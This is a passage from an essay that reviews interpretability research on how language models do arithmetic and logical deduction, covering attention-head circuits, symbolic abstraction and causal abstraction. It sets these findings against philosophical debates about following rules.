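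Two other papers from 2026 support the view that the two camps are studying much the same parts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports finding the same kinds of addition feature as Anthropic in single neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, and notes that Nikankin and colleagues had already found them there. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, showed that three Llama models use a shared set of neurons for arithmetic in symbols, word problems and code. Sometimes a model solved a problem in one format but failed on the same numbers in another. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed run fixed over 97% of these failures in addition and subtraction. However, the successful run had already reached the right answer, so this result shows where the answer is but not how the neurons compute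 it.

The periodic account fits some models better than others. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) identified the part of a model's activity that controls its answer, then tested only the most periodic directions within it. These directions recovered 84% of the effect in Llama3.1-8B but 23% in Gemma4-12B, a Google model that writes numbers one digit at a time. How a model splits numbers into tokens may matter a good deal. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that this determines whether periodic structure appears at all in models trained on addition from scratch.

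There is little evidence that language models use column addition. Its distinctive step is the carry, which neither the Clock nor the two-path account requires. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could tell from the activity of Olmo-3-7B whether a column needed a carry. But the best attempt to switch the carry inside the model produced the predicted answer on only 12.5% of 64 problem pairs. The model may hold the information without using it, or use it in a form that these methods cannot isolate.

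### Cues that agree and pathways that oppose

A bag of heuristics and the syllogism circuit both add up scores, but their parts affect wrong answers differently. In the invented subtraction, every neuron raises the score of 158. The wrong numbers score lower because fewer neurons raise their scores, and no part of the model singles out any one of them. In the syllogism circuit, some heads raise the score of the wrong answer, B, and others lower it.

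If the model adds up evidence from many cues, removing one cue should therefore make several near-miss answers more likely. If a head instead suppresses a particular wrong answer, removing that head should bring the answer back, and removing the heads that promote the answer should improve accuracy.

The sign of a single effect is not enough to tell the two apart, because only the differences between logits matter. Raising the logit for 158 by 2 is equivalent to lowering the logit for every other number by 2. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to find a part that favours a specific wrong answer and another part that counteracts it.

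Lindsey and colleagues found a clear case of features opposing each other in Claude. Features for "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, but other features suppress them if the question is about a familiar person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan. When the researchers activated those suppressing features for a made-up name, Claude named a sport for that person.

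Arithmetic can also involve opposing effects. When Claude is given "(4 + 5) * 3", its features for 4 + 5 make it more likely to answer 9, but they also contribute to the multiplication that gives 27. To answer correctly, Claude needs stronger support for 27 than for the intermediate result, 9.

### When heuristics amount to an algorithm

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic as a cue that predicts the model's answer without fully implementing the correct rule. Each member of a bag of heuristics fits that definition, but all of them together might fully implement the rule.

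Suppose a model's estimate of a sum is always less than 5 away from the truth, and its last digit is always right. Then only one number fits both. With an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5, the candidates are 85, 95 and 105, and only 95 is close enough. Combining these two incomplete cues always gives the right sum, and anyone could write the method as a short program. If the estimate could be off by 6, the method could give a wrong answer. An estimate of 89 for the same sum would lead to 85, because 85 is closer to 89 than 95 is.

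In my view, a set of heuristics counts as an algorithm when the cues cover every case in the intended range and their combination always singles out the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues contrast a bag of heuristics with a genuine algorithm partly because the model makes mistakes. Mistakes alone are weak evidence, since Llama3.1-8B got 98% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums right, and people who know column addition make mistakes too.

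Range is a more serious difference. Column addition works for numbers of any length, but neither a neuron for results between 150 and 180 nor a circle with period 100 is useful for a sum in the millions. Both teams used numbers that fit in a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues say that models that process numbers digit by digit might work differently.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how finely to describe the model's arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues themselves call their features essentially high- and low-precision versions of the Clock. But some of the disagreement is factual, because they also found important features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, which periods do not describe. If the model rotates a helix, a formula with a few periods should predict how each neuron responds to any pair of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formulas lost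 about a quarter of the performance, and nobody knows whether better formulas would recover it or whether those neurons are doing something else. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still described a unified account of arithmetic as an open problem.

A single model may use both heuristics and algorithms. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that compact, general circuits can run in parallel with cruder heuristics. They see this mixture as a difference between models and people. The difference is less obvious for deduction because, according to dual-process theories, people also have more than one way of reaching an answer.

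## Circuits that find rules, apply them and use abstract variables

Someone who reasons with rules has to pick out the relevant premises before drawing a conclusion. The syllogisms that Kim and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium did not test this, since both premises were always relevant. In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) studied problems that do test it.

In one problem, the rules are "P or Q implies R" and "S implies T", P and S are true, Q is false, and the model must determine whether R is true. Each prompt began with a few worked examples answered with short proofs, so the models answered in the same style: "P is true. P or Q implies R; R True." To write even the first letter of this answer, a model has to find the rule about R, ignore the one about T, and take into account that P is true and Q is false.

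Hong and colleagues studied three models with 7 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On problems with "or", Mistral-7B gave a correct proof about 70% of the time and Google's Gemma-2-9B about 83%. Gemma-2-27B gave a correct proof 86% of the time on a mixture of "and" and "or".

### From the question back to the facts

To find the parts involved, the researchers changed the question from R to T. The right first letter then changes from P to S, although nothing before the question is different. By patching activity between the two prompts, they found 13 important attention heads in Gemma-2-9B and sorted them into four families:

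1. Rule-locating heads work at the letter in the question. Head 19.11 puts over 85% of its attention on the place where that letter ends an "implies" statement.
2. Mover heads, such as 23.6, carry information about that statement to the end of the prompt.
3. Fact-processing heads attend to the facts. Head 26.12 puts about 60% of its attention on the sentence that gives the relevant one.
4. Decision heads pick the letter to write. When Gemma is right, head 30.9 puts about 80% of its attention on that letter.

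This order resembles the backward version of modus ponens in Rips's PSYCOP, which starts from the conclusion to be proved. Hong and colleagues don't describe any of the four families as lowering the score of a tempting wrong answer, which is what the suppression head in the syllogism circuit does.

They then tested whether the 13 heads were enough by giving the model one question while holding all the other attention heads at the activity they had on the other question. In the table, 1 means the model favours the right letter as strongly as usual, and −1 means it favours the other question's letter just as strongly.

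| Heads that respond to the actual question | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All four families | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All except the rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All except the mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All except the fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All except the decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The 13 heads recover 94% of Gemma's usual preference for the right letter, and leaving out any family removes most or all of it. This differs from a bag of heuristics, where many small boosts add up. If the effects of the four families were additive, the losses from leaving out each one in Gemma would total 1.94, the distance from 0.94 to −1. They total about 6.1, so the families must depend on one another, as the steps of a procedure do.

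Another experiment supports the idea that the rule-locating heads find the relevant rule. Hong and colleagues swapped the order of the two "implies" statements, which does not affect the answer. They then ran the original prompt, but replaced the part of each head's activity that determines which earlier words it will match with the same part from the swapped prompt. Patching the rule-locating heads had the largest effects, and these heads now matched the wrong statement.

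### What the 13 heads leave unexplained

The 94% figure compares P with S, so it mainly measures whether the model selects the right statement. A model that then chose between P and Q at random could still score well, but that choice is a likely source of mistakes. Mistral correctly answered 96% of questions about the simple statement and 70% of questions about the one with "or". Models' wrong answers to the "or" questions always began with the wrong letter, such as Q when only P was true.

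Hong and colleagues tested this choice separately by making P false and Q true. Giving the changed facts to one group of Mistral's fact-processing heads moved the model's answer about a third of the way from P to Q. These heads therefore respond to which letter is true, but the effect is much smaller than the 94% or 98% for the whole circuit.

The circuit also starts late. The two prompts are identical up to the question, so comparing them cannot show how the model reads "implies", "true" and "or". Hong and colleagues acknowledge that earlier layers may do a lot of processing they did not analyse.

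Gemma-2-27B provides the best evidence that a model responds to a logical word. If P is true and Q is false, "P and Q implies R" leaves R undetermined, and the proof should begin with Q, the fact that blocks the conclusion. With "or" in place of "and", it should begin with P. Heads 23.13 and 23.31 attend to the word "and" or "or" in the relevant statement and help switch the answer when that word changes. The two smaller models were less accurate with "and", so the researchers studied them only on "or" problems. Those models could have found the right statement and named its true letter without using the word "or".

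The 27B model is also less sequential. Some of its fact-processing heads affect the answer directly instead of passing information to the decision heads. This part of the analysis was less thorough because computing power was limited.

A model can be accurate without following a clear sequence of steps. Hong and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a longer version of the problems. The smallest that reliably got every problem right had three layers and no MLPs, and its steps were harder to separate. On questions about an "or" statement, the first two layers favoured a letter that was true, and the third combined this with information about which letters belonged to that statement. The two cues together give the right letter, much as a sum's rough size and last digit can together give the exact sum.

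Other studies have found similar activity on a wider range of problems. Chen and colleagues tested 11 forms of reasoning with "and", "or" and "not". In the middle layers, information about a letter's truth value moved from the fact that states it to the place where an expression mentions the letter. However, they analysed only pairs of problems in which the model answered both correctly. When the facts came first, Llama-3.1-8B did this on 38% of pairs and Mistral-7B on 35%, compared with 25% expected from guessing "true" or "false". Some of the computation they analysed may therefore have produced the right answer by luck. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that write out their deductions have attention heads for matching a rule's conditions and for selecting a rule.

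### Rules in the prompt are premises

Hong and colleagues call "P or Q implies R" a rule, but in logic it is a premise. The inference rule is modus ponens, which lets one infer R from that premise and "P or Q".

Premises cannot produce a conclusion by themselves. A program that only stored "P or Q implies R" and "P or Q" as text would never print R. Adding "if both of those are true, then R is true" would only give the program another sentence to store. Finding a rule in the prompt and using it is therefore different from having an inference rule built in. But a model that reliably gets from such premises to their conclusions must have something that functions as an inference rule, at least for the problems it can solve.

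The 13 heads account for the first letter of the proof. The model writes the conclusion, "R True", after it has written "P is true" and "P or Q implies R". Gemma-2-9B and Mistral reuse their rule-locating and decision heads at the intermediate step, when they select which "implies" statement to write. This is good evidence that the models select relevant premises, but weaker evidence about how they get from those premises to the conclusion about R.

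The worked examples make the last step harder to interpret. They show that a proof ends by repeating the letter after "implies" and adding a verdict, so a model could copy this layout. They also give the right verdict for a kind of argument that misled many of the students in Evans's data. When S implies T and S is false, the expected answer about T is "undetermined". A model that gives this answer may have understood that the conditional doesn't determine T when S is false, or it may have learned from the examples to pair "undetermined" with "false".

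### Chaining implications by copying

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained a transformer small enough to explain almost completely, with two layers, one attention head per layer and no MLPs. Each problem listed five implications in random order and asked whether another one followed from them. For example, "A implies E" follows from "C implies D", "A implies B", "K implies F", "D implies E" and "B implies C". The model learned to write out the chain from A, one implication at a time, and to finish with 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no".

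The syllogism about A, B and C has the same structure, with "all" in place of "implies" and fewer links. To answer correctly, GPT-2 Medium had to rank C above the middle term, B. Maltoni and Ferrara's task doesn't require suppressing the middle term, because the model should write B first and continue from there.

Suppose the model has written "A implies". Its first layer has already marked each letter on the right of an implication with the letter on its left, so the B in "A implies B" carries information about A. The second-layer head attends to the letter marked with A, which is B, and copies it. Maltoni and Ferrara call this rule completion, and it is what an induction head does.

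The same head then finds an implication in the prompt with B on the left and copies it, which starts the next link. They call this rule chaining. When the chain ends, the head checks whether the last letter of the question, E, appears on the right of any implication the model has written.

On 4,096 new problems, the head put 99.2% of its attention on the expected letter when completing a rule and 99.8% when chaining. The model had trained on only 3,072 of about 469 billion possible problems, yet it got essentially all the new problems right, so it cannot have memorised the answers. The model learned this procedure within 250 passes through the data in only about 20% of training runs.

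The model learned to build a chain before it learned to determine whether the conclusion followed. At one point in training, it wrote every chain correctly, but its final answer, 1 or 0, was right only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Written steps were essential to this result. When Maltoni and Ferrara trained larger models to give only the 1 or 0, the models memorised up to 150,000 training problems and did little better than chance on new ones. One earlier model did succeed without writing steps, but it used a shortcut that could not be detected from its correct answers alone. It had learned to count the different letters, because problems with a broken chain always contained one extra letter in that version of the data.

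A transformer can also follow a chain internally. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model to find the path from the root of a tree to a chosen end point, given a list of the tree's connections in random order. At a fork, the model had to determine which branch led to the goal before writing the next point. It found the whole path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

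Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model works backward from the goal, following one connection per layer. It does this with attention heads they call deduction heads, which, unlike induction heads, go from a token to the one before it.

The researchers tested this account by replacing a head's output with its output on a different tree, where the same point was the same distance above the goal. If the head carries only the identity of that point, the replacement should make no difference. For paths of up to five connections, the model performed nearly as well as before. On longer paths, it works backward from several places at once and joins the results. If that is not enough, it uses a heuristic about which nearby points are end points. So even this small model, trained on a single task, combines a systematic procedure with a heuristic.

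Maltoni and Ferrara confirmed the backward search after removing a regularity in how the original data numbered the points. They also point out that a small model shows that a transformer can learn to chain implications, but not that large language models do it the same way. They add that studies of large models usually involve only one or two steps and often cannot rule out a sophisticated statistical shortcut.

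### The same word in two roles

An inference rule applies to any terms, so a system that uses one needs to represent a term's role separately from the term itself. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) looked for such representations in Llama3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta.

The researchers gave Llama patterns of randomly chosen words, so it could not rely on knowing which words usually go together. In an ABA pattern, the last word repeats the first, so after "cup road cup" and "lamp tree lamp", the model should complete "fish stone" with "fish". In an ABB pattern, such as "cup road road", the last word repeats the middle one. The letters stand for roles within each group, so A is "cup" in one group and "lamp" in another. Psychologists have used similar patterns to test whether seven-month-old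 infants learn rules. With two complete examples in the prompt, Llama was right 95% of the time.

Yang and colleagues describe three groups of attention heads. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third word of each example with the words before it and represent its role, A or B. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the roles in the examples to predict the next role. In late layers, retrieval heads find the word with that role in the unfinished group and copy it.

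The most informative experiment gives the same word two different roles. The words here are invented, but the arrangement follows the original:

| Pattern | First example | Second example | To complete | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | cup road cup | lamp tree lamp | fish stone | fish |
| ABB | road cup cup | tree lamp lamp | stone fish | fish |

The two examples end in "cup" and "lamp" in both prompts, and the right answer is "fish" in both. But the last word of each example repeats its first word in the ABA prompt and its middle word in the ABB prompt.

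Yang and colleagues ran the ABA prompt and patched in a head's activity from the ABB prompt. The model should still answer "fish" if that activity represented only the word, but should copy "stone", the second word of "fish stone", if it represented the role. "Stone" is not the right answer to either prompt, so a head that only carried over the ABB prompt's answer could not produce this change. The patches that pushed the model toward "stone" were concentrated in early layers at the ends of the examples and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, as the account predicts.

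The test for retrieval heads kept the pattern the same and swapped the last two words, so that "fish stone" became "stone fish". The heads that carried this change were in later layers.

Removing the highest-scoring heads in any of the three groups quickly brought the probability of the right answer close to zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had a similar effect only after the researchers had removed nearly all of the model's heads. Ordinary induction heads do not explain the result, since the score for symbolic induction correlated at only 0.13 with the standard induction-head score across the model's heads.

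It correlated at 0.82 with a score for heads that produce "function vectors", which represent the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Yang and colleagues conclude that these are essentially the same heads, and suggest that function vectors can carry out symbolic computation. But the overlap also allows a simpler description. With only two patterns, the middle layers need to represent only whether to copy the first word or the middle one. Such an instruction would not depend on the particular words, but it would be much more limited than a general system of variables.

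The variables are also not fully abstract. The activity of the first two groups mostly reflects a word's role, but also contains some information about which word it is. Yang and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that this might explain why content affects language models' reasoning and that the human brain may process symbols in a similarly approximate way.

### How varied training data changes the solution

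In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied where these mechanisms come from by training networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. Most of the networks were transformers the same size as GPT-2 small. Each prompt contained one complete example and two words of a new group. Li and Webb compared the networks using a measure called the flip rate.

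To calculate the flip rate, they average a network's activity at the third word over 1,000 ABA prompts and, separately, over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same words. Because the words are the same in both sets, the difference between the averages reflects the pattern. In every layer, they then subtract the ABA average and add the ABB average on a new ABA prompt, and do the reverse on a new ABB prompt. The flip rate is the percentage of prompts on which the network then gives the answer that the other pattern requires. The averages cannot contain that answer, because each test prompt has its own words.

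More varied training data led to higher flip rates:

| What varied in training | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different prompts | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Size of the vocabulary | 0% with 50 words, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Share of words that always had the same role | Near 0% when all did | 98% when none did |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |

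Two of these comparisons are hard to interpret. The networks trained on only 200 prompts failed on new prompts, so they had not learned the task. The ten patterns were five words long, such as ABCBA, while the two patterns were three words long, so the increase from 5% to 95% could be partly due to length.

The experiment with fixed roles gives the clearest evidence that a network can succeed using token statistics. If "cup" is always A in training and "road" is always B, a network can learn facts about individual words instead of comparing words with one another. Networks trained this way did almost perfectly on ordinary test prompts. But those with a vocabulary of 100 words failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles. Networks with a much larger vocabulary passed this test even when every word had a fixed role in training.

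Some networks learned one solution and then the other. With 50 words, a 12-layer transformer reached 95% accuracy while its flip rate was still 0%. The flip rate rose sharply only after about 6.5 times as much training. Li and Webb infer that the network first relied on simple statistics of the tokens and later developed a symbolic mechanism. A much smaller two-layer transformer took longer to learn the task, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution.

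A low flip rate does not prove that a network relies on statistics, because the intervention changes activity only at the third word of the example. A network could reach the end of the prompt before comparing the third word with the first two and copying the right word from the new group. Such a network would follow the pattern for any words, yet its flip rate could be zero. The test with reversed roles is better evidence of a statistical solution because it shows the network failing.

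Li and Webb expected the design of transformers to matter, since attention is well suited to comparing words and to using one piece of information to find another. They removed three features that might help with this, one at a time. The flip rate stayed at 100% in two cases and was about 90% in the third. They then trained a plain MLP, which has no attention and receives all the words at once. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, although it needed about twice as much training as a transformer to learn the task.

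Li and Webb conclude that varied data, rather than a network's design, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms. Their result also means that a high flip rate can show that a signal independent of the particular words controls the answer, but not how the network uses that signal. They say it is an open question how an MLP carries out the task.

Li and Webb's small transformers work only partly like Llama3-70B. Both have symbol abstraction heads, which identify the pattern, but they apply the pattern differently. In Llama, symbolic induction heads predict a role and retrieval heads fetch the word that fills it. The small transformers keep the two words of the new group in separate parts of the residual stream, according to their roles. When the pattern is ABA, later layers appear to rotate these representations so that the right word ends up where the network reads out its answer. Li and Webb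 suspect that training on a greater variety of patterns would produce the other heads found in Llama, but they have not tested this.

They also found the effect of varied data in a task closer to Hong and colleagues' lists of facts. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", a network should answer "tall", so it has to remember which attribute goes with which person, much as a reasoner has to remember which letter is true and which is false. Changing the network's internal label for the pair made it give the other person's attribute on 100% of prompts when words had no fixed role in training, but on only 44% when every word had a fixed role.

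### Continuing a pattern is not deduction

None of the experiments with ABA and ABB patterns tests deduction. After two ABA examples, "fish" is a sensible guess for completing "fish stone", but the examples don't guarantee it. If Llama answered "stone" instead, it would break the pattern without contradicting anything in the prompt. The prompts also contain no "if", "all" or "not" for the model to interpret.

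*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* nevertheless cites work on abstract reasoning circuits as evidence that networks can implement forms of symbol processing. Taylor Webb co-wrote the article and both studies of word patterns, so it is not an independent assessment. Describing the circuits this way is reasonable if "symbol" means a representation of a role that different words can fill. But networks can use such symbols in invalid reasoning as easily as in valid reasoning.

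To apply modus ponens, for example, a reasoner has to recognise that the same sentence occurs in both premises, whatever that sentence is. A mechanism like the symbol abstraction heads could help with this. However, the invalid argument from "if A then B" and "B" to "A" also repeats a sentence across its premises. To accept one argument and reject the other, a reasoner has to distinguish the "if" part from the "then" part. Maltoni and Ferrara's model distinguishes the two sides of an implication, but it can do so by position because every implication in its prompts has the same layout.

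## The view that rules and circuits describe different levels

Rules and circuits may describe the same system at different levels, as addition and transistors do in a pocket calculator. An inference rule specifies which conclusion to draw, or the steps for reaching it, whereas a circuit is the set of parts that performs the computation. If so, Kim and colleagues could be right about every attention head in GPT-2 Medium, and the model could still be applying a rule.

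### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard version of this idea in his 1982 book *Vision*. He distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts. Marr's example was a cash register, which computes sums. It may use decimal digits and carrying or binary numbers, and either procedure can run on gears or electronics.

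Rules and circuits can both describe the algorithmic level, so the charge of mismatch does not hold. Logic belongs to the computational level when it serves as a standard of which conclusions are valid, but mental logic is a theory about the steps of reasoning, and PSYCOP even specifies the direction in which each rule runs. Millière and Buckner place mechanistic interpretability at the algorithmic level too, because it describes how information flows through a network and what operations the network performs on it. A description of a circuit can include both a part of GPT-2 Medium, such as "head 11.10", and an operation, such as "lower the score of a repeated letter", that a quite different machine could perform.

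Both kinds of theory therefore make claims about steps, but the steps differ in size. PSYCOP matches two premises to a rule in one step and does not explain how neurons might do the matching. A network might need a dozen operations for that step, some of which could raise or lower scores. A weaker version of the objection still holds. Anyone who says that a circuit works without a rule has to show that its operations do not together carry one out.

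### The dispute over implementation in 1988

Cognitive scientists had a similar argument in the 1980s about neural networks, which they called connectionist models. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* compared these with "classical" models, which manipulate symbols as a computer program does. Both have internal states that represent things, but only classical models require representations built from parts, as sentences are built from words. Fodor and Pylyshyn called such a system of representations a language of thought.

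In a classical machine, the symbol for "P and Q" contains the symbol for P, so a single operation can extract the first part of any such symbol. A simple connectionist network might instead have one unit for "P and Q", another for P, and a learned connection between them. It would need a separate connection to get from "R and S" to R, and it could easily have one connection without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human minds do not have such gaps. For example, nobody can infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q".

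*Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) presents their argument as a dilemma. If a network only associates unstructured representations, it cannot explain much of cognition. If it processes structured representations, it merely implements a classical model and adds nothing to psychology.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, rejected both options and proposed a level of analysis between symbols and neurons. The variables at this level are numbers that correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. He argued that symbolic rules only approximate the behaviour of such a system, much as Newtonian physics approximates quantum mechanics. He accepted that people sometimes follow rules consciously, as a beginner follows instructions, but attributed intuition to a different process.

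Errors can help show whether a network implements a rule or the rule only approximates what the network does. A network that implements the rule should make errors when part of the procedure fails, for example when it runs out of memory. If the rule is only an approximation, errors should also depend on details that the rule ignores, such as which words replace A and B. Language models' sensitivity to content fits the approximation view better. This evidence isn't decisive, because a rule theorist can attribute the sensitivity to processes that operate before or after the rule.

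In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) made a different argument against the dilemma. They argued that connectionists had already made many attempts to give networks structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

Induction heads in transformers strengthen their case. An induction head relies on an earlier head's record of which token came before each token. Millière and Buckner compare the place that holds this record to a variable in a program, since the same operations run whatever token it holds. Nobody designed this mechanism, and it is part of a network that also adds up many small influences on each score. Calling a model a "neural network" therefore does not show whether a particular inference depends on structured representations.

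### Fitting, mirroring and consulting a rule

"Using a rule" can mean several things. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* quotes a rule for riding a bicycle from Johnson-Laird: turn the handlebars so that the curvature of your path is proportional to your angle of imbalance divided by the square of your speed. Cyclists behave roughly as this rule requires, though hardly any have heard of it.

In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour guided by a rule. He held that people are guided by a rule only if they know it and can state it. He was arguing against Noam Chomsky's view that speakers follow rules of grammar they cannot put into words. Quine objected that different sets of rules can fit exactly the same behaviour, and that it was unclear what would make one of them the set a speaker follows.

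Martin Davies answered this in the 1980s with an account of tacit knowledge that built on work by Gareth Evans. Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One speaker might have 100 separate dispositions, each for understanding a single sentence. Another might have one internal state per word, and the state for each name would help to explain how the speaker understands the ten sentences containing it. The two would behave identically until they suffered damage. If the second speaker lost the state for one name, they would stop understanding all ten of its sentences at once. Davies held that a person tacitly knows a rule when the causal structure of the process behind their behaviour mirrors the structure of the rule.

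Applied to modus ponens, this gives three senses of following a rule:

| Sense | What has to be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour fits the rule | The answers agree with modus ponens | A list of memorised answers |
| The process mirrors the rule | One internal cause is at work in every inference of that form | A program with a single procedure for modus ponens |
| The reasoner consults the rule | The reasoner has a statement of the rule and uses it to decide what to infer | A student with a logic textbook |

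Training can move a network from the first sense to the second. Millière and Buckner recount experiments by Nanda and colleagues on small transformers that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The networks first memorised the sums in their training data and failed on new ones. They then developed a general procedure based on rotations, and finally lost the memorised answers. Once a network had memorised the training sums, its answers to them fitted the rule for addition, and further training changed only how it produced those answers, from recalling stored pairs to applying one procedure.

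Mental logic is a claim of the second kind about people. Untrained people accept modus ponens without consulting a statement of it, and the theory could be false even if their answers agreed with logic.

### Why some rule must be built in

A reasoner could not work only by consulting rules, because adding premises does not produce a conclusion. Lewis Carroll made this point in his 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". The Tortoise accepts two premises, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but does not yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees but still does not draw the conclusion. It wants a fourth premise, that if the first three are true, the conclusion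 must be true, and so on without end.

Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, finds the same problem in the idea that people reason by means of beliefs about rules. Suppose a woman believes that anyone who may rationally believe P and "if P then Q" may also believe Q. She knows that Socrates is human and that if he is human, he is mortal. To apply her rule, she has to reason that if she may believe both of these things, she may believe that Socrates is mortal. She then has to conclude, since she may believe both, that she may believe he is mortal. This inference is itself an instance of modus ponens, and her belief about the rule was supposed to explain how she can make such inferences.

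The regress stops only if the reasoner at some point draws a conclusion from the premises without first consulting a statement that permits the step. In *Small Steps and Great Leaps in Thought*, Schechter calls a rule basic if a thinker uses it without relying on beliefs about it or on other rules.

A basic rule can cover a large inferential step. Schechter imagines aliens who go straight from "x, y, z and n are positive integers and n is greater than 2" to xⁿ + yⁿ ≠ zⁿ. Their rule never leads from truth to falsehood, because the second statement follows from the first by Fermat's Last Theorem. He argues that they are still not justified in using it without a proof, whereas people are justified in using modus ponens. For a network, the analogous question is the factual one of whether it goes from "All A are B" and "All B are C" to "All A are C" in one built-in step or several. Carroll's argument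 is compatible with either.

The argument also does not settle whether the built-in step has to be a formal rule. Valaris thinks it does not, and proposes that people reason by ruling out ways the world might be, a view that resembles the theory of mental models. But a system that rules out possibilities needs a built-in procedure for doing so, or it will face a regress of its own.

On this view, researchers should not expect to find modus ponens stored as a statement inside a language model, and failing to find one would not be evidence against rule use. If a model has the rule, it consists in how activity in some parts of the network changes activity in others.

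### How findings about parts can refute a rule

Davies's account gives a reason not to treat the two levels as independent. A theory that posits one internal cause common to all modus ponens inferences is false of a system with separate mechanisms for lemons, cups and numbers, even if the system never makes a mistake. Disabling the mechanism for lemons would leave inferences about cups intact, just as Evans's first speaker could stop understanding one sentence and still understand the other 99.

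Researchers would need to rule out other explanations before drawing this conclusion. Separate parts might process the words "lemon" and "cup" and pass the result to a shared part that makes the inference. Different connections can also carry out the same procedure, as Makou and colleagues found for copying. Conversely, a shared part is weak evidence for a rule if it only detects the word "if" or copies a word to the end of the prompt.

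The syllogism circuit in GPT-2 Medium gives mixed evidence on whether inferences that share a form have a common cause. Removing the heads that Kim and colleagues found using arguments with letters also harmed performance on arguments with words, so the model does not have wholly separate causes for different contents. But most of those heads also contribute to tasks that involve no deduction, so they are not yet a common cause specific to inferences that share a form.

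### Causal abstraction and a worked example

Causal abstraction makes the idea of mirroring precise. It is a relation in which interventions on a network have the effects that a simpler, higher-level algorithm predicts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for a system to implement a computation. The condition is

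τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω gives the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's activity into values of the algorithm's variables. The equation requires that running the network under i and translating the result with τ give the same values as running the algorithm under ω(i).

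The usual test is an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have had on a different input. Take an algorithm that follows two implications. It first finds the letter that A leads to and stores it as M. It then finds the letter that M leads to and gives that as its answer. In this invented example, an arrow means "implies":

| Run | Implications in the prompt | M | Answer |
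|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A → B, B → C, D → E | B | C |
| Source | A → D, B → F, D → G | D | G |
| Base, with M from the source | A → B, B → C, D → E | D | E |

In the third run, the algorithm gets the base prompt, but M is set to the source's value. It looks up where D leads in the base prompt and outputs E.

To test a network, the experimenter patches the activity that is supposed to represent M from the source run into the base run. If the network now answers E, it has used the copied activity as the algorithm uses M. An answer of G would suggest that the activity already contained the source's final answer, and an answer of C would suggest that the patch had no effect. This method adds to activation patching an explicit algorithm that predicts the new answer, which neither prompt would produce alone.

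Researchers repeat this over many pairs of prompts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. At 100%, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network on those prompts, and below that it is approximate.

Choosing which activity to copy is the hard part, because variables seldom have their own neurons. Suppose two neurons have activities x and y, and the network represents M by x + y and something unrelated by x − y. Copying x alone would disturb both. If the base has x = 3 and y = 1, and the source has x = 5 and y = 5, the experimenter should set x to 6 and y to 4, which gives the source's sum, 10, and keeps the base's difference, 2. Using the sum and difference in place of x and y amounts to rotating the space of possible activities.

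Geiger and colleagues studied a network that judged whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or differed in both. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. The researchers found no sets of individual neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but they did find the variables after rotating the network's activation space.

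### Mappings that fit anything

An experimenter who is free to choose any mapping between a model's activity and the variables in a set of rules could claim that the model follows almost any rules. Philosophers raised this problem about computation in general long before anyone tested it on language models. John Searle argued in 1992 that, on a loose enough definition of computation, the wall behind him was running a word processor.

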